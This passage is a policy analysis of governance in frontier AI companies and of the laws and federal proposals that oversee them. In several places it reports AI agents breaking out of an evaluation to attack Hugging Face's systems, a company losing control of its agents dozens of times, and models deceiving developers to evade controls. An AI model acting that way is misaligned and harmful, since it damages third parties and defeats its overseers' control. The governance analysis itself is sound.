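- deciding what to do about it
- carrying out the decision
- checking that all of this happened

One person can hold several of these functions, and in a small company someone usually does, but some combinations are risky. A manager who makes both the determination and the decision can avoid an unwelcome delay by finding that the model is just below the threshold. A team that checks its own work is unlikely to report that it missed a deadline.

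The table shows whom five companies name for each function. The entries for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy, and those for OpenAI come from several documents published since April 2025. The entries for the other three come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of policies in force in 2025. A dash means these sources identify nobody.

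| Company | Produces the result | Makes the determination | Decides what to do | Carries it out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | —, though the officer oversees it | Internal review; yearly outside review of procedure |
| OpenAI | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group assesses; leadership has the final say | Leadership | Safety, security and research teams, for urgent alerts only | Safety and Security Committee; legal and compliance reviews |
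| Google DeepMind | — | — | An "appropriate governance function" | — | Reviews by an unnamed body |
| Meta | — | — | A leadership team | — | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | Senior executives with delegated authority | — | Internal audit |

The column for carrying out the decision is the emptiest, perhaps because companies think this too obvious to write down when managers already run their own teams. But OpenAI's training run in September continued for more than two hours after a person started reviewing the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). With that many runs to cover, it would help to always have one person on duty who can stop a run without asking anyone else.

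Google DeepMind's framework used to be more specific. Version 2 named three councils that might be involved in a decision, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Version 3 replaced their names with the "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that a change in the text doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice, and the same councils may still meet. But if a model crosses a threshold, an outsider no longer knows which body should have acted.

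### An Anthropic Risk Report from draft to approval

Colleagues criticise the draft of a Risk Report, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the internal criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the drafters can't keep an objection from them by leaving it out of the report.

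The two executives make "the ultimate determination" both on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The officer's duties include approving such decisions, so the officer's refusal should block the plan, but the policy doesn't state this outright.

After approving the report, they must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Whether the board and the Trust can do more than read the report depends on the kind of decision.

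| Decision | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | Told after approval | Told after approval |
| A Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Consulted | Must approve |
| Whether to hold an outside review that the policy doesn't already require | No stated role | Can require one |
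| A change to the policy | Must approve | Consulted |

Ordinarily, then, Anthropic can go ahead without either body's agreement. A board can usually overrule a chief executive under its general powers, but the model may already be on sale by the time it does. The board would then have to reverse a decision that customers and staff were relying on, which is harder than withholding approval beforehand.

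The rule on marginal risk is stronger, because the chief executive and the officer can't go ahead by themselves. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major role". The officer interprets the policy where it is unclear, so that judgement probably falls to one of the two people whose power the rule limits. They could describe competitors' models at length and still maintain that they decided on other grounds. The board and the Trust would see the report afterwards and could object.

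Anthropic added the Trust's powers over outside reviews in April 2026. It also made regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards a formal requirement, so the Trust doesn't have to wait for a finished report. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each judge that a report is "significantly redacted". If the report is on a highly capable model, that judgement makes an outside review compulsory, and the other three can't prevent it.

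This procedure covers determinations made in a Risk Report. For determinations made between reports, the policy refers only to "we", so it doesn't identify who made the November determination on automated research that Anthropic announced in its filing for investors.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the member of staff responsible for putting Anthropic's policy into practice. Anthropic lists six duties:

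- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving decisions to develop or release models, based on the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as partnerships to distribute a model, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
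- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. The July 2026 policy describes the post but doesn't name its holder or specify who appoints that person or who can dismiss them.

Whoever interprets the policy can determine whether the board has a say. In 2024, Anthropic's staff replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of how well models work on their own. Anthropic believed that the new tasks gave better evidence, and it may well have been right. But it later disclosed that, on one reading of the policy then in force, the change required a formal policy update, which would have needed the board's approval. On a narrower reading, staff could change the test without asking the board.

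When one officer does all of this, staff know whom to ask, and the person who approves a release also knows what the policy requires. But the officer helps write the rules, applies them to particular models and oversees whether the company follows them. An officer who misinterprets a rule is therefore poorly placed to notice the mistake. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report a breach to someone else, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

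### OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board committee

OpenAI gives the assessment and the decision to different people. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, advises OpenAI's leadership. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group works from two staff reports, one on what a model can do and another on its safeguards.

This separation gives the board a record of any disagreement, so it can ask why the leadership went ahead with a release the group advised against. But Stelling and colleagues note that the leadership can also decide without the group. That presumably keeps the group from holding up a decision indefinitely, though it also lets leaders avoid a recommendation they expect to dislike.

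In November 2026, OpenAI described the process in weaker terms, writing in its post on managing risk from training to deployment that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The post covers many routine decisions, such as moving a model from research to employee use, so the group may still review every major release. OpenAI would need to say which decisions must go to the group.

It is also somewhat unclear who produces the results. In February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, became OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the advisory group depends on the people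 who run the tests. If those people work for the managers whose models they test, a problem could disappear from the evidence before the group sees it.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to review the company's safeguards over 90 days, then made it a permanent oversight committee. In September 2024, SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

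The April 2025 framework instead lets the committee review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee therefore doesn't need to approve each release in advance. As at Anthropic, the executives' decision normally stands unless the directors intervene.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in October 2025, when it restructured under the scrutiny of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It promised them that the committee could require further safeguards for a model, including halting its release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. Because OpenAI made this promise to public officials, it presumably can't withdraw it just by rewriting a company policy.

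However, a power over releases has limits because incidents can happen when no release is pending, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. To prevent such an incident, the committee would have to know about risky tests while they were running and use its powers over development as well as release.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, another board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the risks for the purposes of EU law. Its section on responsibility for managing risk names two OpenAI companies and the Irish board, but no individual. For more detail, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach.

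OpenAI's directors have a less clearly defined role in changing this document than Anthropic's board has in changing its policy. Several executives and the advisory group can propose changes, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which doesn't clearly mean that either must approve them. OpenAI can wait up to 30 days after a change before publishing its reasons.

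### The three lines model

Banks and other risky businesses often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line is the operating teams, such as bank staff who make loans, and they are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is a risk department, which sets limits and advises and challenges the operating teams. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs. They normally report to the board so that managers can't suppress their findings.

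In an AI company, the teams that train and release models would be the first line. A chief risk officer, with staff who review the tests and can object to a release, would be the second. Auditors, the third line, would check that the tests took place, that the right people saw the results and that any required action happened on time. They wouldn't have to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon. After OpenAI's September incident, for example, an auditor could have compared the time of the alert with the time the run stopped and asked who had the authority to stop it in between.

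Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fits the model neatly. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second, because the officer both approves decisions and oversees the policy. If the officer also leads research, as Kaplan did when he took the post, the two lines overlap even more. OpenAI's advisory group looks like a second line, but its members are company leaders, some of whom may run the teams whose work they review.

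The third line is mostly missing. In its May document, OpenAI promises regular legal and compliance reviews, and an assessment of the framework at least once a year. These are useful, but the legal department also manages changes to the framework, so it would partly be checking its own work.

Three lines don't guarantee good decisions. Many banks had all three before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks. Having three lines can make people less careful if the operating teams assume that the risk department will catch their mistakes and the risk department assumes the same of the auditors. A small developer may also lack the staff for all three. For the largest AI companies, though, a few auditors cost very little compared with training a model.

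### What twelve frameworks say about governance

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the practice and 75% if the framework covers it in substantial detail with only minor gaps. One researcher scored the criteria on governance and another scored the rest. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores. The study includes the passages and reasoning behind each score, so readers can challenge the scores.

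Anthropic scored highest on governance with 49%, followed by G42, an Emirati AI company, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Meta scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, both below the median of 20%.

| Practice | Highest score | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | 9 of 12 |
| A central team that coordinates risk management | NVIDIA, 50% | 9 of 12 |
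| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 |
| An oversight body in addition to the board | Anthropic, 75% | 10 of 12 |

The median score for a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had nothing on internal audit. Even Microsoft got only half marks, because its framework mentions independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure.

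Companies scored much better on rules for deciding whether a model can go ahead, with ten of the twelve getting at least 50%. So most frameworks explain how the company will decide, but few provide for someone independent to challenge the decision or check it afterwards. OpenAI got 90% for its advisory group but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because the leadership can decide without the group.

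Most of the governance measures that individual AI companies lack already exist somewhere in the industry. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would get 75%, far more than any company achieved. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow much of their governance from other industries, whereas they may have to invent new methods for measuring the risks of AI. This seems right, since measures such as appointing an auditor don't require a scientific breakthrough.

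These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security work. The study counted only the frameworks, so it would have missed such a council even if it were active. The scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a report on the model's capabilities and risks.

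SaferAI also had a stake in some of the results, since it had proposed the standard behind the criteria and helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's scores are for its 2025 policy, so they don't reflect the powers the Trust gained in 2026. None of this casts much doubt on the zeros, because readers can check whether a framework mentions an auditor.

### Should the chief executive judge the company's own model?

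At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive plays a central role in deciding whether the company's model is safe enough. One objection is that chief executives also answer for revenue, launch dates and the share price, which gives them strong reasons to want it judged safe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar complaint about OpenAI as a whole when he sued the company in November 2026, though he has yet to prove it in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

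The objection is stronger when the evidence is unclear, because the finding then depends more on judgement, and it matters more who makes it and what they stand to lose. If a test has a fixed pass mark, a biased judge can do only limited damage. But in February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's lower threshold for automated research, and admitted that ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

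Supporters of giving the duty to the chief executive argue that only the chief executive can commit the whole company. Stopping a large training run may mean disappointing customers, moving engineers to other work and missing a date promised to investors. If a safety officer gives the order, the people affected can appeal to the chief executive, who then makes the decision anyway, but later. A board can also hold one chief executive responsible more easily than a committee whose members can blame each other. And if an advisory group could block releases, the leadership would have more reason to fill it with people who rarely object.

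This is a good argument for letting the chief executive decide what to do, but a much weaker one for letting the chief executive decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Judging test results takes expertise and time, but no authority over budgets or customers. A company could have its risk staff make that judgment and still let the chief executive choose the response. If the chief executive went ahead despite a warning, the board would have the staff's finding and the reasons for overriding it.

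The two decisions are harder to separate when the policy prescribes a drastic response. If crossing a threshold automatically stops all training, whoever determines that it has been crossed has in effect decided to stop. A chief executive would be reluctant to hand that power to someone else. But under Anthropic's current policy, crossing the research threshold mostly leads to more analysis, disclosure and review, so the company could delegate that determination without giving up much power.

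Requiring a second signature is another partial solution, and Anthropic's procedure comes close to it. Suppose a chief executive would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the officer makes the same mistake equally often but independently, both will clear it 4% of the time. If the officer follows the chief executive half the time and judges independently otherwise, the figure rises to 12%. A second signature also causes more unnecessary delays. If each person would independently hold back a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so 19% of the time.

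Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the officer can disagree without losing their job. Banks often protect chief risk officers by requiring the board's approval to appoint or dismiss them. Anthropic could give its board or the Trust the same role in choosing and removing the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI could send every recommendation from its advisory group directly to the Safety and Security Committee, with the leadership's reasons for any rejection. Either company could make its change and still leave the final decision with its chief executive.

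## What the law requires of developers and how regulators enforce it

A chief executive who overrides a warning from the risk staff may have to explain the decision to the board, and in some places the company may also have to explain it to a public official. Laws for developers of the most capable models are in force in the European Union and California, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

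The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but a company that refuses must still show the European Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Duty holder | Main deadlines | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
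|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Provider | Notify the Commission within 2 weeks; report serious incidents in 2 to 15 days | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2025. Enforcement powers: August 2026 |
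| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; for the fullest duties, also annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developer; large frontier developer | Publish changes to the framework within 30 days; report incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
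| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Mainly large frontier developers | Publish changes to the framework within 30 days; get an audit every year | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no accompanying revenue test. A start-up with one very large model could therefore be subject to all the EU duties. In California, it would have to publish basic information about the model and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power. An amendment adopted California's revenue test instead and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

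The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a new model would increase that revenue by a tenth, delaying it for a month would cost the company about $167 million in revenue, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, more than the revenue it would lose from a three-month delay.

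### Who sets the threshold

The numbers in the table determine which developers the laws cover, but all four sets of rules leave it mostly to the developer to decide when a model is dangerous.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also explain the developer's safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. New York requires similar documents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

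California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. But the statute doesn't specify a test or a score, so one developer could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice and another at a model that outperforms the best virologists, and both could comply.

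The EU code puts more limits on the choice. A provider that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the provider's model hasn't reached. It must also write acceptance criteria, which state how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin. If a risk isn't acceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

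In the EU, the provider still chooses the tiers, but it must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. A company might decide that its chatbot may answer up to 100 of 500 requests for dangerous help. In California, the attorney general could penalise the company if the chatbot exceeded that limit, but would find it much harder to object to the limit itself. The Commission could challenge the limit as too lenient for a company that claims to be managing the risk.

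The code also requires a company to assign responsibilities that resemble the three lines model. Some executives must be responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who can't also be in charge of research or products, must support and monitor how risks are managed. Someone, such as a head of internal audit, must provide assurance that the process works, and a board committee or similar body must oversee all of it. An officer who also led research, as Jared Kaplan did when he became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would not seem to qualify for the monitoring role. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework.

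### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy could expect criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled customers or investors. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the legislative digest on CalMatters. The developer chooses what it commits to in the framework, but failing to comply is now a violation in itself, which the attorney general can penalise.

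Illinois also treats a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, along with failing to report an incident or get an audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois law, so only the attorney general can use it to make a developer follow its framework.

The attorney general first has to learn of the breach. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also extends protections for whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These sources would reveal some breaches, but developers write the reports themselves, and an employee who speaks up takes a personal risk even with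 legal protection. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework.

A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a breach can be hard to establish even when the facts are public. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first release at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had not applied them, so the group argued that the company had broken SB 53.

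OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It said its tests did not indicate that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute was therefore mostly about what OpenAI meant by its sentence. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the watchdog. But OpenAI would benefit from courts' reluctance to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. Nobody knows which approach a California court would take to a safety framework.

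### Why enforcement may weaken the promises

Suppose two companies test the same safeguards and find that 8% of dangerous requests get through. The first company promised in its framework to keep this figure below 5%, while the second promised only "appropriate safeguards". The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, though their models are equally dangerous. The first company would therefore have good reason to adopt the second's vaguer wording next year.

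SB 53 lists topics that every framework must cover, so a company can't publish an empty one. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. But a company can cover every topic vaguely without making a false statement. It can also weaken a specific promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Another response is to write a separate document for the law. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps it alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will "do one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'" if necessary. OpenAI also keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

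A company can reasonably defend having two documents. If the attorney general could fine it for missing any goal in its main policy, it would stop writing down goals that it might miss. A separate legal document lets it guarantee a minimum while setting higher goals in its voluntary policy. But readers then have to check which document contains a promise. If it appears only in the voluntary policy, the company may be able to break it without violating SB 53, unless it has also misled people about what it was doing.

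OpenAI's legal document refers to its Preparedness Framework. An attorney general could argue that this reference makes the Framework part of the legal promise. OpenAI could answer that it cited the Framework only as background.

Regulators could do better by specifying the minimum content of a framework. For each threshold, they could require the framework to name the test, the result that triggers action, the deadline and who must act. New York seems the most likely state to try this because its new office can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office would have to decide how specific a test can be without becoming outdated, a problem Anthropic failed to solve in its own policy.

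### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its framework. The act also covers the auditor's access to the company, how long the company must keep records and how it must publish the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

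The audits could counteract the incentive to be vague. An auditor can do little to check whether a company has kept a vague promise, and if the audit report says so, the company has some reason to be more precise. But Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, so a company could hire one who accepts less precision.

An audit of compliance also doesn't show the public whether the threshold was sensible. A company whose threshold allows its chatbot to answer 100 of 500 dangerous requests could pass every year. Because of the start date, a developer could break its framework in early 2027 and not face a compulsory audit for a year or more. The federal government may get developers audited sooner by less formal means. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to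 hire outside safety auditors.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU code and SB 53 both set shorter deadlines for some kinds of incident, but they rank the dangers differently.

| Deadline | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California |
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU code |
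| 72 hours | A critical safety incident | New York |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | EU code |
| 10 days | A death | EU code |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | EU code |
| 15 days | Any other critical safety incident | California |

The code allows five times as long to report a death as to report a power cut. One possible reason is that a warning in the first days is more useful when other people may still be able to limit the damage, as with a failing power grid or a stolen model. California's 24-hour rule follows the same logic, because it applies when a death may still be preventable.

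The deadlines also start from different events. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before New York amended its law, the state's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could delay that determination by investigating slowly, so a report under the 72-hour deadline might arrive later than one under the 15-day deadline.

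Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face under the EU's rules depends on the definitions. OpenAI learned between 18 and 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so if the EU code's rule on cybersecurity breaches applied, the report was due between 23 and 25 July. But the agents ran on experimental models, and the EU's duties may not cover a model the provider hasn't put on the EU market.

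California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen between 2 and 4 August, but only if the attack was a critical safety incident. Most of the categories in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack apparently caused none of these. It might fit the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. However, SB 53 excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and what OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation was designed to elicit could be disputed. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model breaks out of its environment and gets into somebody else's systems. Anthropic included a similar rule in the federal bill it drafted this autumn.

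### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request, so it does not have to establish that a model is dangerous before penalising a company for hiding test results.

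The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, though it has no special powers over frontier models. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If a company advertises a safety commitment that it doesn't keep, the FTC could treat that as deception even if no state law requires the commitment.

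State attorneys general have also relied on older laws. In October, eight states filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety*). The states base their claims on consumer protection and public nuisance law. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, its order would create a duty triggered by a threshold, with a much stricter condition than any statute now contains. The court would also have to decide what counts as showing alignment, which researchers have not agreed on.

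California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, yet assured the public that it ran those tests under strict controls. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

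OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has found. That may be true, but it wouldn't by itself be a defence if OpenAI had misdescribed its own controls.

The older laws have advantages for a prosecutor. The state can bring a nuisance claim without showing that OpenAI crossed a threshold or broke its framework, so ambiguous wording in the company's policy wouldn't defeat the claim. The penalties may also be larger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court might count each misled customer as a violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. But a nuisance case can take years, and the company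 doesn't know in advance exactly what it must do to avoid one.

By early December, none of these actions appeared to have produced a penalty or a judgment, and California had announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The lack of penalties isn't strong evidence that the new laws are weak, because the EU's powers were only four months old and two of the three state laws had not taken effect.

### Who could block a model under the federal proposals

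A fine comes after the event, but a government may want to stop a model before it does harm. The US government did this in 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. The restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Congress had not written a procedure for such cases, and most of the federal proposals from that autumn would create one.

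| Proposal | Who could block a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | The federal government | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Amodei's principles, November | Regulators | The risk is unacceptable, or the model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety |
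| Altman and Brockman's call for standards | Not settled | Capability limits that laboratories would share |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by refusing approval | Before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |

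Only Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge to decide whether to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a court to suspend the model. The bill would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

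Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The company had recent experience of this, as the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before its models were suspended. A judge would make it harder for officials to use a safety power against a company they dislike.

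Zvi replied that the order should be reversed for a dangerous model, with the government stopping it first and the company going to court afterwards. He pointed out that the laboratory chooses the evaluator, who might be the government's only inside source of information. He also objected to the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, which would have excluded the Hugging Face attack. In response to criticism of the thresholds, Cimino noted that Anthropic had taken them from California law and agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

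The thresholds look misplaced in the draft bill. In SB 53, they help define the risks that a company must assess, so a mistake only adds an unnecessary paragraph to a report. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department must prove, among other things, that they would be met before anyone can stop a model. With 72-hour-old evidence from one evaluator, the department may not be able to show that a disaster on that scale is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

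Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published principles that went considerably further. They would give regulators the power to block models and require companies to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

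That waiting period is the easiest part of his plan to enforce, because it needs only a date and a finding that the model is much more capable. His capability thresholds need much more work. Amodei proposed no values for them and would have an expert agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set them. Some of his critics think the whole approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants Congress to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

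Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". But no one yet enforces the shared capability limits OpenAI's leaders have suggested, so it isn't clear who could order a company to stop if it passed a limit without adequate safeguards.

The bills in Congress are more definite about what happens if the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any release of an advanced model, so without a decision the model would stay off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a model. The bills thus differ on who bears the burden of proof, an issue that also affects a company's own determinations. Requiring approval protects the public better when evidence is thin, but it also lets a slow or understaffed regulator hold up harmless models.

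Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight, which could amount to banning fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, eight months after the first Illinois audits could begin.

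None of this is close to becoming law. Bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

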